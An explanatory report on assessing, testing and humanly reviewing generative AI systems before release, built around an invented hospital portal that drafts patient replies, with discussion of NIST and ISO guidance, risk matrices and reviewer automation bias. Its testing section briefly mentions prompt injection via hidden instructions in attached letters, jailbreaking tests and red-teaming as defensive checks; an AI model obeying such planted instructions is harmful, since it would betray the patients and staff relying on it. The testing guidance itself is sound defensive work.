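# Risk assessment, pre-release testing and human review for generative AI in organisations

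## What has to be decided before a generative AI system is released

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or code in response to a request. Most of the systems that organisations use are built on a large language model, a program that composes its answer piece by piece from statistical patterns in its training text. Companies, hospitals and public bodies use such systems to draft letters, answer customers, summarise records and, increasingly, carry out tasks in other software. In this report, the deployer is the organisation that uses a system in its own work, and the provider is the company that builds or sells it. A deployer has three main safeguards against harmful output: assessing the risks of the intended use, testing the system, and having people review what it produces.

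In an invented example, a hospital group uses an AI system to draft 10,000 replies a month to patients who write through its online portal. Five per cent of the drafts contain a consequential error, meaning one that could cause harm if nobody corrected it, such as a wrong dose or advice to wait a week when the patient should come in that day. A real hospital would not know its error rate when it had to decide whether to switch the system on, and this causes much of the difficulty.

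### What the hospital would be switching on

The model is one of several parts of the system. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a guide from a Singapore government agency, lists the other usual parts. An input filter screens the patient's message and may remove names. A system prompt, a set of standing instructions, fixes the tone and limits of the reply. A retrieval component searches a knowledge base, here perhaps the hospital's guidelines and the patient's record, and passes what it finds to the model with the question. An output filter checks the model's draft for content that should not go out. The system also includes the staff who read the draft and the screen on which they read it.

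Each part of the system can fail separately, and different companies often supply the parts. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) point out in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* that changing any component changes how the whole system behaves. A hospital that rents a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google controls the instructions, documents and filters, but not the model's training data, when the model is updated or what the provider logs.

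The provider will have tested the model in general, but not with the hospital's records, instructions or patients. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes an exercise that paired 17 deployers with 16 specialist testing firms, and it gives context and complexity as two reasons for testing the whole application. Context matters because an invented fact that would be a nuisance on a staff helpdesk can injure a patient. Complexity matters because every data source and connection adds a place where something can break. The testers seldom found standard public question sets useful, except for checking whether a public-facing system would produce offensive or dangerous content. The foundation did not ask to see the test results, so the pilot is evidence of what deployers thought worth testing, but not of how well their systems did.

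Better evidence comes from Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), who measured in *Challenges of Auditing* how much a model's answers depend on how it is accessed. They put 50 patients' questions, three times each, to the same OpenAI model through ChatGPT and through the programming interface that businesses use to build their own products, with the system prompt left empty. With GPT-5.3, answers averaged 377 words in ChatGPT and 268 through the programming interface, and they asked the patient for more information in 76% and 54% of runs respectively. With GPT-5.4, ChatGPT asked for more information less often than the programming interface did, in 52% of runs against 77%. The medical content varied much less between the two. Still, it matters whether a draft asks a patient a follow-up question, and a hospital that had tried the model in ChatGPT would have had the wrong expectation of the product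 it was about to build.

The company that hosts a model can also affect how consistent its answers are. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, Suzuki (2026) had commercial models judge whether documents about blood glucose meters met a requirement, and sent each request several times. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict between runs on 4 of 70 requests through Anthropic's own service and on none through Amazon's. A gap that small could be chance. The passages it quoted as evidence changed on 11 requests through Anthropic's service and 1 through Amazon's, which is much less likely to be chance. Suzuki detected no such gap for the six other models, so the study suggests that hosting can make a difference but gives little indication of how often it does. A hospital's test record should therefore name the hosting service and the settings as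 well as the model.

### Why ordinary software testing is not enough

A hospital's IT department tests software by feeding in an input, comparing the result with the expected one, and recording a pass or a fail. In *AI Assurance*, Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) at the software consultancy Thoughtworks trace the difficulty of testing generative AI to this method's assumption that the same input always gives the same output.

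Suzuki's experiment contradicts that assumption. It tested fourteen commercial deployments, each a model reached through a particular service. Each deployment received 70 requests five times a day on two consecutive days, and the requests specified the least random settings the service accepted. Twelve of the fourteen changed their verdict on at least one request. Claude Opus 5.5, through Anthropic's service, did so on 11 of the 70 within one day. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdicts throughout the first day but a different verdict on one or two requests the next day, although the model name had not changed. A one-day check would have passed it as stable.

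The variation depends partly on how a company runs the model. Suzuki got identical output every time from an openly available model on his own server, configured for this purpose. Most deployers, however, rent the provider's machines and cannot configure them. Suzuki did not measure accuracy, and a repeatable answer can still be wrong, as when a system gives the same wrong dose every time.

Testing also has to allow for a wide range of inputs. A payment form accepts only an amount and a date, but patients can type anything into a portal, including three questions in one message, a misspelt drug or a worry about somebody else's child. When Pu and colleagues tried ChatGPT's special mode for health questions, it did not switch on for 8 of their 50 questions, all of which concerned another person's health. Nobody can write out every message in advance, and small changes of wording or layout can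 affect the answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 136 groups of four closely related questions, simple enough for most people to answer. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The paper also estimated how often a model would get a whole group right if it had to answer each of the four questions correctly four times in a row. The average for the same five models fell to 85.8%.

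Those percentages do not carry over to patient letters, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. The gap between being right on one try and being right every time does carry over, and testers can detect it only by asking each question more than once.

Wrong answers from a language model can also look exactly like right ones. Ordinary software often fails visibly, with a crash or an error message, but a model can state something false in the same competent prose as everything else it writes. This is called confabulation or hallucination. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites studies in which people took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. A right answer can also mislead. IMDA gives the example of a system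 that answers correctly even though its search fetched irrelevant documents. An exact-match test would pass this system, but the fault might show up when it answers the next patient's question.

### Two decisions that go by one name

No test result, then, can assure the hospital that tomorrow's reply to a particular patient will be right. The hospital therefore needs to separate two decisions that are both called release. System release is the decision to put the system into use, including for which messages, in which clinics and with which safeguards. Output release is the decision to send one reply to the patient. The hospital decides on system release once, and again whenever something important changes, but it decides on output release 10,000 times a month.

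NHS England's guidance on ambient scribes, products that listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, covers both decisions. *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* directs the adopting organisation to prepare for system release by assigning a Clinical Safety Officer and identifying hazards, including missing or incorrect information in the note. A companion page for staff, *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, directs clinicians to check that their organisation has approved the product. It also states that they remain professionally responsible for the information the product collects on their behalf. The organisation's approval of the product does not confirm that an individual note is accurate.

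People also correct problems at both levels. In a radiology example from *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a radiologist who finds a wrong result overrides it and changes that patient's report. A governance committee can limit the system to certain groups of patients, and a clinical lead can suspend it. The radiologist's correction protects one patient but doesn't change the system, and the committee can't act on the correction unless someone passes it on.

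If managers confuse the two decisions, they may treat their approval of the system as approval of every letter it drafts, or they may test the system too little because a clinician will sign each letter anyway. If the hospital sends replies without anyone reading them first, it has made the decision on outputs in advance, by rule, for every message the rule covers.

### What each safeguard can reveal

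A risk assessment is a documented judgement of what could go wrong in a given use, how likely and severe that would be, and which safeguards the use needs. It is the only one of the three safeguards that can start before there is a system to try, and so the only one that can lead the hospital to decide not to build it. The assessors can draw on published lists of hazards, such as the one for generative AI from the US standards institute NIST, and on people who know the work. For example, a nurse who handles the portal may know that patients mention chest pain in the last line of a message about a repeat prescription. But an assessment does not measure how the system performs, so it can record wrong doses as a severe risk without showing whether the system gets one dose in twenty wrong or one in twenty thousand. Darapaneni and colleagues also say that impact assessments tend to turn into checklists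 and that organisations rarely revisit them.

To measure how often the system makes errors, the hospital runs it on a fixed collection of messages and marks the drafts against set criteria. This gives an average error rate for the kinds of message in the collection. The average may justify confidence in the system as a whole, but it cannot show which drafts contain the wrong dose, and it holds only so far as the test messages resemble the real ones. The hospital can also have people deliberately try to make the system fail, which is called red-teaming. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that a failure to find risks does not show that the risks are low, particularly when the people searching had little time or access.

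In human review, a competent person examines the substance of an output and can change or reject it before it takes effect. The reviewer can compare the actual draft with the patient's record, which no assessor or tester could do, but review works only if the reviewer makes that comparison. Mitchell and colleagues argue that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable, because people tire of approving things and come to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, which psychologists call automation bias. Their paper is a position paper, not an experiment, though it builds on decades of research into automation. A reviewer who reads one draft at a time may also miss a pattern that a test would expose, such as slightly worse replies to patients who write in poor English.

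The usual argument for having several safeguards is defence in depth. Bengio and colleagues illustrate it with slices of Swiss cheese, where one layer stops what slips through a hole in another. This works only if the holes are in different places, and in a hospital they may well line up. If the assessors never think of a parent writing about a child, the testers will write no such messages and nobody will tell the reviewers to check for an adult dose. The people responsible for each safeguard therefore have to share what they find. Testers need the assessment to know what to look for, reviewers need the test results to know where to look most closely, and assessors need the reviewers' corrections to add hazards they had missed.

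### Where the person stands

The most common promise about human review is "a human in the loop", which can mean several arrangements. Darapaneni and colleagues describe three positions a person can hold, which would look like this for the hospital.

| Position | What the person does | If the person does nothing | How the arrangement tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Approves each reply | The reply stays unsent | Approval becomes a reflex when the queue is long |
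| On the loop | Watches the replies and intervenes in some | The reply goes out | Attention fades, or alerts become too many to follow |
| Over the loop | Sets the aims and reviews the totals | Replies keep going out under the old aims | Harm to a single patient comes to light late |

The third column is the quickest way to tell the positions apart. It follows a distinction by Baum and Laux that *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) takes up. A person is in the loop if the process can't produce any output without them, and on the loop if they stand outside the process and can stop, change or override its output. Baum and Laux use the word "oversight" only for people on the loop, but most guidance uses it for all three positions.

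A deployer can combine different forms of human review. A hospital, for example, might have a clinician approve every reply that mentions medication, a nurse watch appointment messages as they go out, and a committee review the monthly figures. Approving each step soon becomes impractical with an agent (a system that carries out a task through many actions of its own), because it may take hundreds of steps.

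Twelve of the 17 applications in the Singapore pilot had a "human in the loop", but that phrase does not specify what those people did, how long they had or whether they could say no. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object to the phrase for this reason and compare its use to greenwashing, because it gives an impression of safety without describing any safeguard.

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on policing, argues that organisations adopt general-purpose AI to save time and expertise, but meaningful review requires that same time and expertise, so they cannot have both the full saving and the full safeguard. With older, narrower tools, a person only had to judge whether a result made sense in its wider context. A language model does the analysis itself, and checking that analysis can mean repeating it. How much this matters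 depends on the task. A clinician who checks a drafted summary of a long medical history has to read the history, so the draft may save little more than the typing. Checking the dose in a reply against the patient's prescription takes a few seconds, so the hospital can keep most of the saving and still have a person check the reply.

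## Assessing the risk of a use and setting the checks it needs

Some outputs take far longer to check than others, and some do far more harm when they are wrong, so one rule on testing and review can't suit every use of generative AI. A deployer sets the rule for each use in that use's risk assessment. The assessor describes the use and its limits, lists the people it affects and what could go wrong, and rates each hazard by severity and likelihood. The assessor then chooses safeguards, estimates the residual risk (what remains once the safeguards are working) and names the person who accepts it.

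### Guidance from NIST and ISO/IEC

The main US guidance is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (AI 600-1, 2024). It is free and voluntary, and groups many suggested actions under four functions. "Govern" covers policies, roles and how much risk the organisation will tolerate. "Map" covers the use, its setting and its possible harms. "Measure" covers tests and other evidence of how the system performs, and "manage" covers what the organisation does about the risks it has found. A hospital would write its rules for all AI systems under govern, list the hazards of its patient portal under map, record error rates under measure, and decide under manage whether to limit the system or switch it off.

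The profile concentrates on governance, testing before deployment, incident disclosure and content provenance (tracing where content came from). Many of its suggested actions therefore concern watermarks and the origin of data, and will not help a hospital worried about dosing errors. NIST expects organisations to pick the actions that fit their role.

The profile is also more than two years old. It adapts NIST's general *AI Risk Management Framework* from 2023, and NIST announced on the framework's web page in 2026 that it was revising the framework. In mid-2026 the page still listed the July 2024 text as the profile for generative AI. A deployer that builds its procedures on AI 600-1 should expect to update them.

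ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), is a narrower document from the international standards bodies. An impact assessment is a risk assessment centred on the people and groups whom a system affects. The standard covers when to carry one out, who is responsible, who approves it and how to keep it under review. It also lists what the written assessment should contain: intended and unintended uses, data, models, the languages and places in which the system will run, the people it affects, benefits as well as harms, foreseeable misuse, and the measures taken in response. An annex provides a template.

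Both documents cover harm to individuals and groups, but they produce different results. Following NIST gives the hospital rules for the whole organisation, including risk tiers, approval thresholds and an inventory of its AI systems. Following ISO/IEC 42005 gives it a file on one system, which can feed into the wider risk assessment covered by a companion standard, ISO/IEC 23894. A hospital could sensibly use NIST to write its rules and ISO/IEC 42005 to fill in the file on the portal. Some laws require an impact assessment in any case.

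### Describing the use, the people and the hazards

"An assistant for patient communication" is too vague a description to assess. A usable description might be "The system drafts replies in English to adults who write through the portal about their own appointments, test results or prescriptions, and a clinician approves each reply." This excludes children, people writing on behalf of someone else, and messages in other languages. The exclusions also need to be enforced. If the portal doesn't prompt senders to say who a message is about, the system will keep drafting replies to parents who write about their children.

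*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* gives a deeper reason for narrowing the use. It argues that older AI tools had one defined task, so developers decided what counted as a right answer before building them and could calculate an error rate. A language model will attempt any task a user can describe, and many of those tasks have no agreed standard of success. A reply can contain only true statements and still mislead by leaving something out. The paper concludes that nobody can measure accuracy when the range of possible outputs is unlimited, and adds that packaging a general model as a specialised tool may only make it look narrow.

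This objection is strong against assessing "the assistant" as a whole, but weaker against assessing particular faults. There is a right answer to whether a dose matches the prescription, and usually to whether a message describes an emergency, but not to whether a reply is wise or kind. The assessor can therefore break the use down into questions that have an answer, and record the rest as risks the hospital can't measure. NIST also suggests recording such risks, along with why they can't be measured.

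The list of affected people should include more than the patient who receives the reply. Other patients are at risk if the system can reach their records. Clinicians are responsible for text they did not write, and patients who telephone instead of using the portal may wait longer if the new system takes up staff time. NIST advises deployers to consult affected communities and experts in the field, partly because the people who build a system may not foresee these effects.

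An assessor can start identifying hazards from the twelve risks that NIST considers unique to generative AI or made worse by it. Seven of them apply directly to the portal. The most obvious is confabulation, and NIST gives the example of a false summary of a patient's records that could lead a doctor to the wrong diagnosis or treatment. The system could also expose health information (data privacy), write worse replies to some groups of patients (harmful bias or homogenisation), or give dangerous advice to someone who mentions self-harm (dangerous, violent or hateful content). "Human-AI configuration" covers problems in how people and systems work together, including automation bias. Information security includes attacks on the system, and "value chain and component integration" includes faults in parts that the hospital buys from other companies.

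The other five risks will usually matter less to a hospital that uses generative AI to draft letters. They are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; environmental impacts; damage to the integrity of public information; intellectual property infringement; and obscene or abusive content.

None of the twelve clearly covers what may be the portal's worst hazard, a draft that deals correctly with a repeat prescription but ignores the chest pain in the patient's last line. Such a draft contains nothing false. An assessor could stretch NIST's definition of confabulation to fit, because it includes output that diverges from the input, but could easily miss the problem when working down the list. NHS England's guidance on ambient scribes does list missing information, so a deployer should look for guidance on its own kind of use before relying on a general list.

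### Rating four hazards

The hospital could rate severity on a scale from 1 to 4, where 1 means annoyance or wasted time, 2 means harm that staff can put right, 3 means serious harm that is hard to undo, and 4 means death or permanent injury. Here are four hazards of the portal, with invented figures for a month of 10,000 drafts.

| Fault in the draft | Worst credible result | Severity | First guess at faulty drafts per month | Planned safeguard |
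|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed emergency | A patient dies waiting at home | 4 | 0.2 to 10 | Clinician reads the patient's whole message before approving the reply |
| Wrong medication instruction | Fatal overdose | 4 | 20 to 400 | Clinician compares the dose with the prescription |
| Privacy leak | A stranger learns another patient's diagnosis | 3 | 1 to 20 | System can open only the record of the patient who wrote |
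| Clumsy tone | The patient feels brushed off and complains | 1 | 1,000 to 3,000 | Style rules in the system prompt |

The estimate of missed emergencies combines two guesses. Staff think that 20 to 50 messages a month describe a problem that needs same-day care, and the assessors guess that the model will miss 1% to 20% of them. NIST suggests basing such estimates on the expected use, experience with similar systems, public incident reports and feedback from outside the project team. Even with this information, the ranges will be wide for a new system.

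The most severe credible hazard should set the risk tier, the class that determines which tests and what kind of review the use must have. With an average, a thorough assessor who listed more minor faults would arrive at a lower rating than a careless one. The four severities here average 3. Adding four trivial faults, such as spelling mistakes and overlong replies, would lower the average to 2, although no patient would be any safer. The hospital also cannot make up for a death by producing many well-written letters.

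This rule covers only credible hazards. Without that limit, it would put every use in the top tier, because a language model can in principle produce lethal advice in any setting. A system that books meeting rooms might conceivably tell somebody to double a dose, but people don't consult it about medicines and it has no access to prescriptions. Likelihood therefore still serves as a rough test of whether a hazard belongs on the list. Assessors could abuse that test to remove inconvenient hazards, so they should write down their reason for excluding each severe one.

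The rule also gives the hospital a reason to divide the use. Messages about parking and appointment times carry little risk of a wrong dose, so they can go in a lower tier if the portal can reliably separate them from the rest. If it can't, the lower tier isn't justified, because a patient will sooner or later mention chest pain in a message about parking.

### Turning a tier into obligations

NIST lets organisations keep the risk tiers they already use for other systems or revise them for generative AI, rather than supplying its own. It lists factors to consider when revising them. These include harm to public safety or fundamental rights, untruthful or offensive output, psychological effects on users, uneven effects on different groups, potential for malicious use, new security weaknesses, dependence on other IT systems, and performance that varies over time. NIST also suggests setting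 minimum performance thresholds for a "go" or "no-go" decision, asking stakeholders which uses would be unacceptable, and having a plan for halting a system that turns out to be too dangerous.

NIST's list does not expressly include how much a system can do without a person. This autonomy matters more now that many systems act as well as write, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, gives it much more weight in a framework for bank examiners. OCC (2026) classifies systems by the consequences of failure, how much agency they are given and how closely people oversee them, not by technical sophistication. On this basis, a simple rule-based program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

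Morrison Foerster's summary for banks, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), lists further factors, including whether staff can reverse a decision, how sensitive the data are and how widely the system's permissions extend. ("Super intelligence" is the regulator's current term for AI in general.) The law firm notes that the framework creates no binding requirements. Reversibility is also a useful factor for hospitals, because staff can correct a wrong appointment time with a second message but can't undo the disclosure of a diagnosis to the wrong person.

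Human oversight is an awkward factor to include when setting a risk tier, because the tier determines how much oversight is required. If the hospital puts the portal in a lower tier because a clinician will read every reply, but that tier does not require that review, the rating depends on a check that may not happen. It is safer to set the tier as though there were no safeguards, and to count them only when estimating the residual risk.

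The hospital's tiers might then look like this.

| Tier | Example of a use | Minimum tests before system release | Review before output release | Who signs off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: annoyance or wasted time | Drafts of a staff newsletter | A short test set of ordinary requests | The member of staff who asked for the draft reads it | Team manager |
| Medium: harm that staff can put right | Replies about appointment times | A test set drawn from real messages, with repeated runs and separate results for different patient groups | Automatic checks hold back doubtful replies for a person; staff read a sample of the rest | Head of department, with the data protection lead |
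| High: serious or irreversible harm | Replies about symptoms or medicines | All of the above, a separate test set for each severe hazard, red-teaming, and a trial of how many planted errors the reviewers catch | A qualified clinician approves every reply | Clinical safety officer and medical director |
| Not permitted | Changing a prescription without a clinician | None, because the hospital does not build it | None | Nobody can approve it |

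The table follows NIST's advice to set the kind and strength of evaluation in proportion to the risk. The last row matches a clause in the ISO/IEC standard on thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses. The details are a matter of judgement, and another hospital might reasonably want every reply about appointments read before it goes out. It matters more that managers agree on the table before any particular project comes up, because a team with a launch date has an incentive to argue that its own system needs fewer tests.

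The person named in the sign-off column should be senior enough to refuse and should not be someone whose project depends on approval. Higher tiers should require more senior sign-off, because a team manager should not accept a risk of death on behalf of patients.

### Where severity-by-likelihood grids go wrong

Many organisations combine the two ratings in a risk matrix, a grid with severity along one side and likelihood along the other. Each cell has a colour or a score, and the score is often the two ratings multiplied together. Suppose the hospital rates likelihood from 1 (at most one draft in 1,000) to 4 (at least one in ten). A missed emergency is rated 4 for severity and 1 for likelihood, so its score is 4. Clumsy tone is rated 1 for severity and 4 for likelihood, so its score is also 4. This method therefore gives the same priority to an error that could lead to a patient dying at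 home and one that could leave a patient feeling brushed off.

The ratings are ordinal, which means they put things in order but don't show how far apart they are. Death is not four times as bad as annoyance just because its rating is four times as high. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed mathematically that typical matrices can compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards correctly and unambiguously, in some cases less than 10%. They can give the same rating to risks of very different size, and a higher rating to the smaller of two risks. They do worst when severe events are rare and mild ones common. Cox found that a matrix can then be "worse than useless", because it leads to worse decisions than choosing at random.

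That result is worrying for anyone who assesses generative AI, because drafts often have this pattern, with awkward phrasing very common and missed emergencies very rare.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) gives an example of a risk matrix ranking two fuel leaks in the wrong order. The first leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the second spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably get the highest rating for frequency. The first would rate as negligible in severity and medium risk overall, while the second would rate as high risk overall. But the first leak spills 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

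The example assumes that damage depends on the total amount of fuel. If a stream can absorb a steady drip but not ten pounds at once, the military rating might be right. A colour in a grid does not record which assumption the assessor made. Cox also notes that subjective inputs can lead two users to give opposite ratings to the same risks.

Defenders of matrices reply that critics misunderstand what matrices are for. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* presents the matrix as a screening tool for deciding which issues to treat first and which need no more attention for now. The risk practitioner Talbot argues that people rarely use a matrix for the analysis itself, but analyse likelihood and consequences separately and may then use it to set priorities.

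This is only a partial answer, because a wrong ranking is a mistake about priorities. Organisations can reasonably use a grid to separate hazards that need a closer look from those that don't, as long as any hazard with a severity of 4 gets one, whatever its likelihood. They shouldn't use it to choose between two serious hazards or to decide how much to spend on each. Cox calls for caution in using matrices and a careful explanation of the judgements behind them, but not for abolishing them.

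For the serious hazards, the hospital can replace the scores with quantities. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), a notice about draft guidance on technology risk, recommends expressing risks in financial, mission and reputational terms, so that executives can compare them with other risks. Money works well for staff time or compensation claims, but any price on a missed heart attack rests on a contested value judgement. It is simpler to estimate how many missed emergencies would get through to patients:

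emergency messages per month × share that the drafts miss × share of those misses that reviewers fail to catch

The first two quantities have ranges of 20 to 50 messages and 1% to 20%. Suppose the assessors also guess that clinicians would catch 50% to 90% of the misses. The lowest estimate is then 20 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.02 missed emergencies a month, which is about one in four years. The highest is 50 × 0.2 × 0.5, or five a month. The true figure is unlikely to lie at either end, since all three guesses would have to be wrong in the same direction, but the range is still too wide for anyone to approve a system responsibly.

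The top of the range is 250 times the bottom. The number of emergency messages accounts for a factor of 2.5, the reviewers for a factor of 5 and the model's misses for a factor of 20. The hospital should therefore start by testing the system on messages that contain an emergency, a priority that a single score of 4 would not have revealed.

### Reopening the assessment after the tests

Until the tests are done, all the likelihoods in the assessment and all its assumptions about how well the safeguards work are guesses. For example, a plan for a clinician to approve each reply doesn't show how many errors the clinician will stop. An assessor who assumes the clinician will stop all of them will record a residual risk of zero for any system. NIST suggests sharing test results with the people who have the authority to approve release, but this is useful only if the assessment can still be revised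 when the results arrive.

Suppose the tests suggest that drafts miss 2% to 5% of emergencies, and a trial with planted errors suggests that clinicians catch 70% to 80% of those misses. The estimate narrows to between 0.08 and 0.75 missed emergencies a month, or roughly one to nine a year. This is far fewer than five a month, but probably still too many for a medical director to accept. The director would also want to know how many emergencies staff miss today without the system, because the fair comparison is with current practice.

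NIST lists four responses to a serious risk: mitigate it, transfer it, avoid it or accept it. The hospital could avoid this one by keeping messages about symptoms out of the system. It could transfer some of the cost to the provider by contract, though the patient would still bear the injury. Or it could mitigate the risk by screening incoming messages for warning signs and sending those straight to a nurse. If the screen picked out nine in ten emergencies, the estimate would fall to between about one in ten years and one a year, assuming the emergencies it missed were no harder to judge than those it caught. They probably would be harder, because a message vague enough to get past the screen is also more likely to mislead the model and the clinician. The hospital would therefore have to test the screen, model and clinician together before relying on the lower figure.

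A good test result lowers the residual risk but not the tier. A missed emergency is just as deadly after the tests, and the low error rate may depend on the checks that the tier requires. The tier can rise if testers find a severe hazard that the assessors left out.

Deployers also need to revisit the assessment later. NIST advises doing so when they connect a model to new documents, retrain it on their own data or move it to a new field, and Morrison Foerster reports that the bank regulator suggests the same after any material change. It helps to mark each figure in the file as a guess or a measurement, with its date and the version of the system it came from. When the provider replaces the model, the hospital can then see which measurements came from the old version and should now be treated as guesses.

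## Building and running tests before release

The widest range in the hospital's risk assessment was for missed emergencies: the assessors guessed that the drafts might overlook between 1% and 20% of them. Testing can replace that guess with a measurement, but the measurement will be misleading if the test messages are unlike real ones, the marking criteria are vague or the grader (the person or program that marks each output) makes mistakes.

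### Turning a hazard into test cases

A test case for the portal needs a patient's message, the record the system would search when the message arrived, and criteria for a good reply. The hospital's archive is the best source of messages, once staff have removed identifying details. People who invent test messages tend to write them too clearly, whereas real patients misspell drugs and bury the important part.

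A random sample from the archive will contain very few emergencies. Staff estimate that there are 20 to 50 emergencies in every 10,000 messages, so a sample of 500 will contain about one to three. The testers therefore need a second set of only emergencies. They can look for past messages that led to an urgent phone call or an incident report, and ask nurses to write more.

The results of the two sets should stay separate. The random sample shows how often ordinary drafts contain an error, and the emergency set shows what share of emergencies the drafts miss. A combined score would depend mostly on how many emergencies the testers happened to include.

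Each set also needs some awkward inputs. Badagi and colleagues recommend covering normal, unusual, ambiguous, unsafe and hostile requests. In their example, a charting program should ask for clarification when the user types only "Sales data", and refuse when the user asks for passwords. They emphasise unsafe and hostile requests because a model update is most likely to change the response to these without anyone noticing. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, adds cases with missing data and conflicting evidence. For the portal, conflicting evidence might be a record that lists two doses of the same drug.

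The testers then turn each hazard into a question that a grader can answer with yes or no.

| Hazard | Test case | Question for the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Missed emergency | A request for a repeat prescription that mentions chest pain in the last line | Does the reply tell the patient to get emergency help now? |
| Wrong medication instruction | A question about a drug whose dose changed last month | Does every dose in the reply match the current prescription? |
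| Privacy leak | A message from one invented patient that asks about another | Is the reply free of details from the other patient's record? |
| Clumsy tone | A complaint about a cancelled appointment | Does the reply acknowledge the cancellation? |

Badagi and colleagues advise that each grading question cover only one fault, because graders mark inconsistently when they judge several qualities at once, and a combined mark doesn't show which quality was at fault. They also recommend mandatory gates, so that a reply with a wrong dose fails however well it does on everything else.

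For many test cases, someone first has to decide what the right answer is. For example, two clinicians can separately judge whether a message needs same-day care, and a third can settle disagreements. This takes time, but reference answers can be wrong even in much simpler material. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues had four people try one question from each question group. In 251 groups, at least three of the four answered correctly. The researchers then audited those groups and threw out 115 for faults such as ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers and variants that had changed the task.

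A hospital should be reluctant to drop a patient's message from its test set just because two clinicians disagree about it. The message is probably unclear in the same way as many that will arrive after release, so a test set without such messages would be easier than the real work. The clinicians can instead agree on a safe reply, such as one that asks about the missing symptom and tells the patient whom to phone in the meantime.

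The developers shouldn't see all the test cases. If they adjust the system prompt until the system passes a particular set of messages, its score on those messages will rise whether or not it has improved on others. Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of their 544 questions private to prevent this. The hospital can let its developers work with part of the test set and keep the rest for deciding whether to release the system.

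### What each kind of test finds

The most basic test checks task accuracy, meaning whether the reply answers the patient's question with the right date, dose or result. A program can check some of this without any judgement, for example by comparing the dose in the reply with the prescription. Badagi and colleagues recommend fixed checks like this wherever they work, because they cost almost nothing and always give the same result.

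A wrong reply may come from the search for documents or from what the model wrote using them, so Badagi and colleagues test the two separately. Testers measure the search's precision (the share of fetched documents that are relevant) and recall (the share of relevant documents it fetched). Suppose a question about a blood-pressure drug depends on four documents in the patient's record. The search returns five documents, including three of those four, so precision is 60% and recall is 75%. If the missing document is the kidney test that makes the usual dose unsafe, the model could write a reply that agrees with every document it received and is still dangerous.

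To test what the model writes, the grader splits the draft into separate claims, such as "your potassium was normal", and checks whether the documents support each one. This finds confabulation but not omissions, such as a missing warning, because it checks only the claims in the draft. To find omissions, the grader needs a list of the points that a good reply must contain, which clinicians write before they see any draft. The grader then looks for each point in the draft.

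Privacy tests can use invented patients whose records each contain a distinctive detail, such as an unusual allergy. Testers then send messages from other patients' accounts to try to obtain that detail. Security tests should include prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the system will read, such as an attached letter. Badagi and colleagues warn that a test set with only normal and unusual requests will systematically miss faults that an attacker can exploit.

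An average can also hide worse service for some patients. Testers can compare error rates on real messages from different groups, or write pairs of messages that differ only in one respect, such as how fluent the English is. The pairs isolate the effect of that difference, but testers may imitate poor English unrealistically, so it is worth doing both. The comparison should concentrate on serious faults, because a system that is equally polite to everyone may still miss more emergencies among people who don't know the word "palpitations".

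All these tests check for faults that somebody has already thought of, whereas red-teamers look for new ones. NIST's generative AI profile describes red teams of ordinary users, experts or both, and notes that the results depend on the team's background and expertise. For the portal, a triage nurse and a few patients would probably find different faults from a security specialist.

A red team tries to cause failures and would probably find more with another week, so the number it finds is not an error rate. Its findings are most useful as new test cases, which testers can run again after every change. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) objects to treating red-teaming as a panacea and calls it "only a small part" of the tools an organisation should use.

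### NIST's criticism of testing before release

In its 2024 profile, NIST warned that the methods then available for testing generative AI might be inadequate, unsystematic or poorly matched to the setting in which people would use the system. One of its examples was testing a model with exams designed for humans, such as professional licensing exams. A model that passes a medical exam will not necessarily answer patients' messages well. NIST also noted that jailbreaking tests, which try to get round a model's restrictions, may not systematically assess whether the system is valid or reliable.

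More broadly, NIST criticised testers for relying on laboratory conditions and standard question sets, whose results may not carry over to real use. It thought generative AI probably made this problem worse, because small changes in a prompt's wording can alter the output and people use the systems in many settings.

One remedy in the profile is field testing, in which people use the system in conditions that simulate real use. The hospital could ask volunteers to read replies to invented messages and say what they would do next. An accurate reply might still fail because half the readers took "contact us if this persists" to mean they could wait a week. A grader comparing the reply with a reference answer would miss this. NIST adds that field tests with large groups can help estimate how likely a harm is in real use, and that participants should give informed consent.

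Much of what NIST has published on evaluation since then concerns automated tests rather than field testing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft guide for deployers as well as developers in January 2026. It presents such tests as useful for organisations short of time or expertise, though unable to meet every objective. In February, NIST published statistical methods for expressing the uncertainty in test scores. NAAIMES (2026), a guide from an international network on AI measurement, does not cover how evaluators should build their own tests or interpret the results, which is most of the hospital's problem.

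NIST has started a voluntary programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the agency cautioned against reading too much into early results, because the first version has few datasets and tasks.

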